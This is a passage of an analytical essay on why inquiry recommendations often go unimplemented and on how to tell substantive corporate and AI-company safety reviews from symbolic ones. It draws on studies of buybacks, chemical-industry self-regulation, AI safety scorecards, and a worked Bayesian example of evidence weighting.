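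The Lords committee called failures to implement inquiry recommendations "inexcusable", particularly those the government had accepted. It proposed a permanent joint committee of both houses to track accepted recommendations, publish the government's progress on them and question ministers. The UK government replied in February 2025 that this was a matter for Parliament, which is correct as constitutional law but also convenient for ministers. The government admitted that there was too often a lack of transparency about accepted recommendations. But it refused to require ministers to get the chair's consent before changing the terms of reference of an inquiry under way, because it considered the existing duty to consult the chair sufficient.

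By March 2026 the government had launched a public tracker of recommendations and changed the Ministerial Code so that officials with expertise in inquiries would advise on new ones. A promised handbook was still to come "in due course", a minister said (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2026). The tracker, also titled *Public Inquiries*, covers recommendations made since 2024. It will be useful for new reports, but a government department runs it, so the government is recording its own progress.

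McKee and colleagues cite a review by the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is about the deaths of babies at an English hospital. The inquiry looked at 29 earlier inquiries from 1994 onwards and found that governments and other bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about one in five. This rate is not directly comparable with Tama's 31 or 50 per cent for the United States, because the British count covers different subjects and may use a stricter definition of adoption.

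One likely reason for the low share is that inquiries take a long time. British statutory inquiries that finished in the five years before 2025 took nearly five years on average. During the seven years of the Grenfell inquiry, Britain had five prime ministers, and seven secretaries of state ran the responsible department. If Tama is right that a crisis creates only a short opportunity for reform, most of these inquiries report after that opportunity has passed. The Bichard Inquiry of 2004, which followed the murder of two girls in Soham, took eight months and led to changes in how the authorities check the criminal records of people who work with children. Longer inquiries can publish interim reports, so that ministers receive recommendations while they are still under pressure to act.

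Responsibility also gets lost between departments. Neil Comrie, a monitor who followed up an Australian royal commission, told the Lords that a single recommendation may contain three or four separate actions, and that officials can easily overlook one of them (Statutory Inquiries Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He wanted a named official and a deadline for each action. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government added that some of the most effective recommendations come from inquiries that involve experts in developing them, and that people who understand how government works should take part too. The Bristol inquiry had tested its ideas in seminars with healthcare professionals, but this evidently did not guarantee that anyone would act on them.

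### Accepted, carried out, effective

A government can accept a recommendation without acting on it, as the Lords' own advice shows. In 2014 an earlier Lords committee recommended changing the law so that ministers would have to announce an inquiry and the choice of its chair separately. The government of the day committed to this. Eleven years later the change was still "under consideration", though the government pointed out that ministers already made the two announcements separately in practice. Inquiry secretaries must also write a paper on the lessons of each inquiry for the next one. At least 25 inquiries have finished since that rule came in, but according to McKee and colleagues very few of these papers exist.

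Asking people whether they have carried out a recommendation usually isn't enough to establish that they have. The royal commission on the 2009 bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria, which killed 173 people, recommended an independent monitor who would report to the state parliament. Comrie held that job and reported every year for four years. One agency reported that its new emergency control centres were ready, with all equipment installed. Comrie sent members of his team to inspect one, and they found that the equipment was there but had not been installed. He reported this to the committee overseeing the agency's work, and says that the agency's attitude changed dramatically once its staff knew that someone would check.

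Those centres would have counted as finished in a survey of written responses. Comrie therefore told agencies to show him the work instead of describing it, and he thinks a monitor needs to know the field well enough to challenge what officials claim. Other inquiries have found simpler arrangements. The Northern Ireland Audit Office agreed to monitor the recommendations of an inquiry into a failed heating subsidy, which was manageable because 42 of the 44 went to the same government. Sir Brian Langstaff kept his inquiry into infected blood open after its final report to watch the government's response, which he could do only because his terms of reference covered the adequacy of that response. The chair of the Grenfell inquiry told campaigners that he had no such power.

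It is even harder to establish whether a change works. Before 2009, Victoria's fire authorities let people decide whether to leave or stay and defend their homes. After the royal commission, they told everyone in a threatened area to leave, and Comrie credits the new policy with a significant fall in deaths and serious injuries. That is plausible, but the number of deaths also depends on how severe the fires are. Shepheard notes that there has been no repeat of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster since an inquiry changed offshore safety, but such disasters are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence on its own.

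A count of adopted proposals can also include reforms that do little or are weaker than proposed. The United States created a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the 9/11 Commission recommended one, but Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, wrote in 2012 that it had been virtually invisible under two presidents. Congress also gave the director of national intelligence less authority than the commission had wanted.

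Governments are sometimes right to reject a recommendation. Norris told the Statutory Inquiries Committee that the government was right to leave out some proposals from the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, because they would have had harmful side effects. But the government also didn't implement the inquiry's proposals on death certificates, and the Mid Staffordshire inquiry had to repeat them. A low adoption rate therefore doesn't show whether a government rejected bad proposals or neglected good ones. Norris wants the law to make public bodies say which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others, so that people outside government can judge their reasons.

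## Do these findings carry over to companies that review themselves?

Neil Comrie could check the claims of agencies in Victoria because the royal commission had published its recommendations and the state parliament wanted to know what happened to them. When a company reviews its own safety, outsiders may never learn what the reviewers recommended. Research on government inquiries therefore only partly applies to companies, and studies of firms that promised to regulate themselves provide more direct evidence.

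### How a company review differs from a public inquiry

A British statutory inquiry can compel witnesses, usually hears them in public and publishes its report, and Parliament and the press can then question ministers about it. The people who review an AI company usually report in private to the board or managers who appointed them, which makes it hard for journalists to ask about their findings.

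But if the people in charge want to act, an internal review should get results much faster than an inquiry. A chief executive can postpone a release the same afternoon, while a government that accepts a recommendation may still need a new law, money and the cooperation of officials who dislike the idea. Internal reviewers can also examine unreleased models and trade secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders.

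AI companies may have strong reasons not to want to act on their own reviews. A company that holds back a model for a year could lose many of its customers to a rival, a risk that a government doesn't face when it spends an extra year on an inquiry. A check before a release also comes before any harm, so no disaster has created the pressure for reform that Tama found so important in Washington. By his reasoning, a company's investigation of a serious incident should lead to more change than its routine checks do.

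### Which findings about inquiries still apply

The closest parallel is probably the Robb-Silberman Commission, which changed the agencies below President Bush but did not address his own conduct. A chief executive who sets up a safety review stands above the company's engineers much as Bush stood above those agencies. Such a review is likely to be fairly good at correcting the staff but poor at examining decisions by the executives who commissioned it.

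Weak follow-through is also likely at companies, though for a different reason. British recommendations got lost between departments and between successive ministers. A company has fewer of these obstacles, but it normally has no outsider like Comrie who goes to check whether the equipment works. Managers can report that a problem is fixed, and the board may have no other evidence.

A company that publishes a favourable review by people it chose should expect at least as much doubt as the judge who cleared the government faced in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment. However, nobody seems to have run this experiment with companies.

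The research on timing is less useful. Blame helped predict when British ministers appointed an inquiry, but an AI company with a safety framework has promised a check before every major release, so blame can't explain why a particular check took place. It could help explain why a company sets up a new committee or special investigation. Tama's advice on membership also needs changing. Partisan balance helps a commission because Congress has to pass its proposals, but a chief executive doesn't need opposition votes. For a company, it presumably matters more whether the reviewers can safely displease management.

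The finding least likely to carry over is that appointing an inquiry does little for the person who appoints it. Companies want to convince investors as well as the public, and investors have rewarded announcements alone. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied more than 400 corporations over ten years. Many had adopted long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie executives' pay to the company's performance. Shareholders could react quite favourably to a plan even when it was only symbolic. Symbolic plans also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. This resembles the claim that ministers use an inquiry to block a more dangerous investigation, but the corporate version is supported by data.

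### Share buybacks that never happened

In the late 1980s, large investors were pressing American companies to show that their managers served shareholders. Many companies responded with share buyback programmes, in which the board approves a plan to return cash to shareholders by buying a certain number of the company's own shares. Share prices tended to rise when companies announced these plans to the press. But the plans set no dates for the purchases, and a company could buy very few shares or none.

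*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, compared with 148 in the five years before. In the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of only 9 per cent a year of the shares it made available.

The study asked whether companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board. Its index of power combined four facts:

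- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned, since directors with more stock have more votes and more reason to defend shareholders

Companies with more powerful chief executives did carry out less of their plans, but the effect was small. With finances, industry and other factors held constant, a one-point rise on the index (about one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly rate of buying, about a twentieth of the average rate of 9 per cent.

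Links to other boards mattered more. Companies often share directors, and a company linked to firms that had bought back none of the shares they had announced bought back about two percentage points less a year than one linked to firms that had bought back all of them. Westphal and Zajac think directors learn from other boards that a company can announce a policy and then ignore it. The effect was stronger at companies with powerful chief executives. Companies that had left their executive incentive plans unused were also less likely to carry out buybacks.

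Companies with more institutional owners, such as pension funds, carried out slightly less of their plans. One suggested explanation is that these investors hold too much stock to sell easily and care about the formal signs of good governance.

A company may have a good reason not to buy back its shares, such as a lawsuit or an unexpected research project. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are more or less random and shouldn't occur more often under powerful chief executives. That is reasonable, but these executives' companies may differ in other ways that the study did not measure. The result is a reason to consider who controls a board when judging its safety committee, but a strong chief executive doesn't prove that the committee is symbolic.

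*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that early adopters of incentive plans were more likely to use them to align executives' interests with shareholders', while later adopters may have wanted mainly to look legitimate. If safety frameworks follow the same pattern, a company that published one only after it had become customary deserves closer scrutiny. Nobody has tested this, and there are far fewer AI developers than companies with incentive plans.

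### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides a longer test of self-review, this time of safety rather than money. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

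The programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but not results. For example, they required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

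King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members polluted less as a result. American factories must report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, so the study didn't depend on the association's own reports. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

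Members tended to be dirtier than comparable firms when the programme started, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the study controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities. However, that stricter test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. There is therefore no sign that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

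The programme could have worked in ways this comparison would miss. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which the study did not measure. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, possibly because Responsible Care drew attention to them, in which case the programme improved the industry without changing how its own members behaved.

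Still, Responsible Care had a lot in common with the early safety frameworks of AI companies. Its members set their own targets, graded themselves and faced no penalty. King and Lenox contrast it with the nuclear power industry's association, which the political scientist Joseph Rees credited with reducing the risk of accidents. That association had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It twice showed the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

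The chemical industry later changed its programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. But the change took about a decade and required emissions data that the companies did not control.

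### When firms keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compares industrial facilities that kept a promise to police themselves with those that did not. It covers American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

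The result about threats seems to conflict with Tama's, since the commissions he studied achieved more after a disaster or scandal. Both could be right, because a president may need an actual reform to satisfy voters after a disaster, while a factory that promises to police itself to escape a penalty may need only the promise. A safety committee that an AI company announces during a scandal could resemble either case, depending on whether anyone keeps watching after the scandal passes.

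Even an outside certificate doesn't guarantee that a firm fully complies with a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified to international management standards. The firms chose how far to comply based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them. A customer who looked only at the certificate would have missed these differences in compliance.

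The companies that most need self-review may therefore be the ones that do it worst. The Clean Air Act results are a reason to give less weight to a company's safety promises if it has broken earlier ones. But those results come from factories whose regulators could measure violations, and AI companies have had such regulators only briefly, if at all.

### Compliance offices under a vague law

A law that requires self-review can produce symbolic structures too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how in a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 American organisations. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises her argument, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure their own compliance.

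Many employers responded by creating special offices and written rules against discrimination. They could point to these as signs of good faith whether or not the offices and rules changed who got hired. Westphal and Zajac mention a case at a small liberal arts college, which Edelman and colleagues had described a year earlier. The college's affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements, while keeping discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

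Edelman's survey measured the spread of these offices and rules rather than the amount of discrimination, so it doesn't show that they were useless. But her argument fits AI safety well. "Unacceptable risk" is at least as hard to define as discrimination, and a law that requires a company to write and follow a safety framework leaves much of the definition to the company. A regulator who checks only that the framework and committee exist will probably find both.

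### Scorecards for AI companies

Nobody has studied AI companies' internal reviews the way King and Lenox studied chemical plants. The broadest evidence comes from scorecards, which depend heavily on what the companies publish.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed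 on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for this average, which can't be right, because with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 the average can't exceed 20.8.)

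A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company left its weights unprotected. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Points can mislead too. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies made no such models, and most of that half got full marks anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

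One of the 30 indicators, whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, is closely related to internal review. A company could pass by documenting that such a team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, failed. So a company can publish a great deal about its models without saying much about whether its safety staff can stop anything.

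The *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and has had four editions. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected company documents, news reports, results from outside safety benchmarks and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, using their own judgment about how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

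| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The experts' comments are more useful than these grades for judging internal reviews. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

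Outsiders can identify that kind of retreat fairly well by comparing the old wording with the new, but they can't tell from the wording what a company would have done under the old pledge. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

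The grades have other weaknesses. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but neither shows how well the company reviews a model. Comparisons over time are also rough. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, announced in December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and a C in the new one. But the new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one of the seven experts was new, so the lower grade may not mean that OpenAI's reviews got worse.

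Unlike the other evidence, the benchmarks don't depend on disclosure, because outsiders can run a released model and see how it behaves. But they measure the model, and a company whose review was a formality could still produce a safe one. Testing the review itself would require something like the chemical industry's emissions data, such as a record of every objection reviewers raised and what management did about it. No AI company publishes such a record.

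The 25 interviews can show how a review fails in practice, which the 480 scores based on company documents cannot, although people with a grievance may be more eager to talk. A company could have earned the point for an "empowered" team by documenting its ethics staff well, even if those staff saw launches take priority, as the people Ali and colleagues interviewed did.

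## Which observable features separate real oversight from reputation management?

A company's own description of its safety staff is weak evidence of oversight. A feature is good evidence if real reviews produce it much more often than symbolic ones do. Whether they do depends largely on how hard the feature is for a company to fake.

### Cheap and costly evidence

Economists study this problem as signalling. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of environmental and social ratings, draws on Michael Spence's 1973 theory. A signal separates good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find it too expensive to copy. Shutting down a coal boiler works as a signal because a communications department can't do it. Endorsing a voluntary framework is a weak signal because it costs about the same whatever the firm does afterwards.

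Paying for a safety review is evidence of real oversight only if the cost would be harder to justify for a company that just wants to look careful. A high price alone doesn't ensure this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a basic outside audit of an AI company could cost $300,000 to $600,000, which a leading developer could easily pay without intending to act on the findings.

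Suppose a company delays a model for three months because reviewers found that it helps people attack power grids. The company loses sales whatever its motives. The delay may be worth the lost sales if the company takes the danger seriously, because it also avoids a disaster. But if the company only cares about its reputation, the delay brings only good publicity, which it could have gotten for less money with an audit.

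*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a "minimalist" review in which a Big Four accounting firm compares a company's high-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes, with the text of its safety framework. The review takes place when it suits the company and delays nothing, whatever the findings. The company then announces that it happened. Homewood and colleagues offer this as a manageable first step, which may be true, but a company that had no intention of changing anything could order the same review and truthfully announce that a famous firm had examined its safety practices.

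The table lists eight features that outsiders can sometimes observe. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured what these features cost AI companies.

| Feature | Where an outsider can look | How cheaply a symbolic review could display it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and timing | Dates of the incident, the report and the decision | Starting after a scandal: very cheaply. Reporting before the decision: less cheaply |
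| 2. Appointment and removal | Committee charters, bylaws, securities filings | Fairly cheaply, unless the company gives up the right to dismiss |
| 3. Independence and expertise | Biographies, financial disclosures, earlier work | Fairly cheaply |
| 4. Terms of reference | The published terms, or the scope section of the report | Cheaply if the terms are broad but vague |
| 5. Access | The report's account of its methods and limits | Cheaply on paper, expensively in practice |
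| 6. Power to delay or stop | Safety frameworks, charters, records of past use | Cheaply until someone uses the power |
| 7. Publication control | Contract excerpts, reviewers' own statements | Expensively, if reviewers can publish without consent |
| 8. Follow-through | Release dates, later checks, testimony, court records | Very expensively, if the company changed a valuable decision |

### When the review starts and reports

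A company may start a review after a scandal to learn what went wrong or to end the bad press, as a British minister facing blame might. The timing alone is therefore very weak evidence either way. A company that reviews itself when nobody is paying attention deserves a little more credit, because it gets less publicity for doing so.

Even then, it matters who picks the date. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company without a fixed schedule might commission reviews only when it expects to do well. An annual review avoids this, but employees may behave better only around the expected date. If a planned release triggers the review, the good behaviour at least comes when the risk is high.

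It is more useful to compare the date of the findings with the date of the decision. The American commission on the 2008 financial crisis reported in 2011, but Just Security notes that the main reform law had already taken effect in 2010. A late review can still improve the next decision, but even a thorough one cannot have been a check on a decision already made.

For AI models, the start of internal use may be a better date to compare with the safety review than the public release. Employees may use a model long before customers can, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever being released. A review that finishes a week before the public launch may therefore come months after the company decided to use the model internally. Outsiders will often know only the launch date.

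### Who does the reviewing

An outsider should find out who appoints the reviewers, how long they serve, who can dismiss them, and whether they can reach the board without going through the managers they are reviewing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has similar questions for prosecutors deciding whether a company under investigation had a working compliance programme or only a "paper program". The questions include whether compliance staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings.

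A charter that protects reviewers from dismissal is good evidence that the company has given up some control. But the company can still wait for a critic's term to end and appoint someone friendlier, or keep control through the board. The research on share buybacks gives a reason to check how many directors joined after the chief executive did. A reviewer who has criticised management in public and kept the job is better evidence than an untested clause.

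Brundage and colleagues borrow several rules for auditor independence from financial auditing. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company under review, and payment should not depend on the result. An auditing firm should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income. The usual benchmark in other fields is 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, although this may be unrealistic in AI because there are so few large developers to audit. An auditor with a fixed fee may still hope for another contract, so Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways of paying auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

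Independence can conflict with expertise. Many people who understand the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and banning them all could leave too few reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders work on an audit if they disclose their holdings and do not lead it. According to Homewood and colleagues, the big accounting firms have the opposite problem, since they know a lot about auditing but little about advanced AI. Combining an accounting firm with a specialist evaluator may solve this, but it could be unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

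Prestige is a poor substitute for expertise or independence. A symbolic review could easily include eminent people who don't understand what the company shows them, or experts who depend on the company for their income. Even well-chosen reviewers are only moderate evidence of real oversight, because they may write an excellent report on the wrong question.

### What the reviewers may examine

An outsider should list the decisions that caused concern before reading the terms of reference, then check whether the terms cover them. The terms are most likely to omit decisions by the executives who commissioned the review, as with the commission that examined the intelligence agencies but not the Bush White House. Narrow terms can let a company meet a commitment "in form but not in substance", as Brundage and colleagues put it. They want reviewers to be able to widen the scope if they discover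 something important during the review.

A compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues use the term, checks only whether a company follows its safety framework. If the framework allows but does not require the company to consult outside experts, no reviewer will find a breach of that clause. Detecting means–ends decoupling requires an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough to control the risk.

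Scope is more useful for detecting a symbolic review than for confirming a substantive one. If the terms leave out the central decision, even skilled and hard-working reviewers can't make up for the omission. But broad terms don't show that a review is substantive, because an organization can promise to examine "all aspects" of an incident even if the reviewers can't see the relevant files.

Access determines whether reviewers can check what the company tells them. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

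- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as internal reports and approval emails
- operational, such as staff interviews and watching people do the work
- technical, such as test results, system logs and the models themselves

Reviewers who see only the first tier can describe how the company intends to govern safety, but they will probably miss a gap between the plan and the work. Brundage and colleagues similarly rank audits by how much auditors must take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, the best current practice when they wrote in January 2026, auditors spend a few weeks on a system and accept most of the company's statements. These auditors can find glaring problems but not a gap between documents and practice. At the second level, auditors gather direct evidence over several months. They can catch sloppiness and selective use of favourable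 test results, but they could still miss sophisticated fraud or a secretly trained model.

The two highest levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible. So even a good review can't rule out some possibilities, and a candid report will describe them. An outsider should look for a statement of what the reviewers asked for and didn't get. "We repeated the company's tests" is much stronger than "the company informed us of its results". If a report thanks the company for its full cooperation but never describes what the reviewers saw, readers don't know how much access the reviewers had.

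Government commissions can sometimes legally compel a company to hand over documents. The chairman of the financial crisis commission said that the rating agency Moody's started producing documents only after the commission issued a subpoena. Reviewers hired by a company normally have no such power, so if the company refuses, they may have no way to get the documents.

### What the reviewers can do with the findings

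A safety review's strongest formal power is to delay or stop something the company wants to do. A company can decide which failures will delay a release before the review or after seeing the findings. Deciding afterward lets managers accept the convenient findings and dispute the rest. Homewood and colleagues think committing in advance gives companies a stronger incentive to fix problems, but they warn that managers in a hurry to release may settle for inadequate fixes.

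An unused power is hard to judge. The 9/11 Commission issued only three subpoenas, and its chairmen thought the threat of more was a powerful incentive. A safety committee's veto could work the same way if engineers fix problems early because they expect the committee to object. The veto could also go unused because everyone knows the committee would never dare to use it. The written rule should show who can overrule the committee, but a record of past objections is needed to see what happens when it disagrees with management.

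Who controls publication is a better test. A company that lets reviewers publish without its consent takes a risk before it knows what they will find, while one that can read the report before deciding whether to release it takes much less risk. Letting the company correct factual errors is normal and fair, but a veto over the conclusions defeats much of the review's purpose.

Readers should check who wrote the public summary and whether the reviewers confirm that it is fair. Contracts are the best source when available, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. But Brundage and colleagues found that most such agreements remain confidential, and that companies sometimes don't even name the evaluators.

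### What changed afterwards

A record of follow-through should list the recommendations, identify who is responsible for each one and include a later check by someone else. The most persuasive entry would be a decision that the company changed even though this hurt its business, for example by withdrawing a popular feature or holding back a model while a rival released one. Under the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors similarly consider whether a company has ever stopped, modified or further scrutinised a deal because of compliance concerns.

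But companies delay products for many reasons. The model may have been too slow, or the company may have been short of computer chips, and safety is a more flattering explanation than either. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) advises political scientists who rely on interviews to treat the evidence as the fact that a source made a claim, not as the claimed event itself. A company with a symbolic review might also say that it had delayed a model for safety. An internal document from before the delay is much harder to explain away, as is testimony from someone who argued against the delay.

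Follow-through also includes how a company treats staff who cooperated. Under the guidance, prosecutors should find out whether a company protects employees who report problems and how many compliance staff leave. Homewood and colleagues explain that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, believe that nothing will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Silence may also make employees richer as a group if they own shares that would rise after a launch.

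Outsiders can look for lawsuits, resignations and public letters. One resignation is weak evidence because people leave jobs for many reasons, but several from the same review team soon after a dispute would be hard to dismiss. A lack of complaints is also ambiguous, since employees may be satisfied or afraid to speak. A promotion for someone who delayed a launch would be better evidence than resignations or silence, though it would also be rarer.

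*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a related point about AI companies in general. People often ask them for public commitments, but outsiders may find it hard to judge how credible these are. It may be more useful to look at what a company reveals through its ordinary business, such as resignations and release dates, which are not mainly meant to impress anyone.

### A worked example with invented numbers

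Several features together can be stronger evidence than any one of them, but readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, helps avoid this. It starts with the odds that a review is substantive rather than symbolic. Each feature multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often substantive reviews have the feature divided by how often symbolic reviews have it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

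This example uses 100 substantive and 100 symbolic reviews. All the numbers are invented to show how the method works, and nobody has collected real ones.

| Feature | Substantive reviews with it | Symbolic reviews with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Began after a crisis | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Independent members | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Changed a decision at a cost | 50 | 10 | 5 |

The odds that a review picked at random from the 200 is substantive are 1 to 1. If it has all three features, and if the features are unrelated within each group, the odds become 1 × 1 × 2 × 5 = 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The costly change raises the odds the most, by a factor of five, while the crisis leaves them unchanged.

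But the features may be related. Perhaps companies make costly changes only when independent members push for them. All 50 of the substantive reviews with a costly change would then have independent members, as would all 10 of the symbolic ones. The odds that a review with both features is substantive would be only 50 to 10, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83 per cent. Someone who already knows about the costly change learns nothing more from the members' independence. Fairfield and Charman state the general rule that the weight of each new piece of evidence depends on the evidence already counted.

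The starting odds also matter. If only one review in five were substantive, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise them to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56 per cent. A reader who thinks most company reviews are symbolic can therefore accept every other number in the example and remain unconvinced that the review is substantive.

Numbers like these can make a guess look like a measurement. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives an example in which two researchers agree on which hypothesis each of twelve observations supports but disagree about how strongly. One gets odds of 156,250 to 1 and the other about 15 to 1. Fairfield and Charman also admit that assigning such numbers is partly arbitrary, but they think it helps people pinpoint where they disagree. Pinpointing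 disagreements is probably the best use of the method for company reviews, and real cases need a verdict in words.

### Objections to the eight features

Competent reviewers should approve a model that is safe enough, so it would be perverse to demand a delayed release as proof of their independence. The invented numbers partly allow for this by assuming that half of the substantive reviews led to no costly change, compared with 90 of the 100 symbolic ones. If a review led to no costly change, the probability that it was substantive falls from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent. The lack of a costly change is therefore evidence against a review, but it is weaker than the evidence a costly change provides in its favour.

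A review that ends in approval can still show smaller signs of real oversight, such as requests for more tests, a rejected first draft or conditions on the approval. A company could also test the review itself by giving reviewers a model with a known dangerous flaw and seeing whether they catch it. This would produce evidence even in a year when every real model was safe. The Justice Department similarly suggests that companies test their hotlines by tracking a report from start to finish.

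Another objection is that there can be good reasons for secrecy. A full report might explain how to get round a model's safeguards or help someone make a weapon. Homewood and colleagues also think that confidential reviews can be more open, because publicity may make employees less candid. But these concerns don't justify withholding everything. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. It makes an exception for sensitive material, including weapons data and methods for defeating safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute calls this "selective disclosure".

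Brundage and colleagues would also keep some details of an audit's scope private, but they think readers need to know who did the assessment, when, why and how. Publishing a reviewer's name or the date of a report rarely helps a criminal. The company can publish a summary that the auditors confirm is fair, while the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Outsiders can reasonably do the same when a company withholds harmless information, but when it withholds technical details, they should usually just be less certain.

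The most serious objection is that companies can learn to display these features without real oversight. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem for audits, citing Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure instead of what it was meant to track. If journalists start checking for independent members, companies will appoint some. As more companies do this, having independent members becomes weaker evidence that a review is substantive, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

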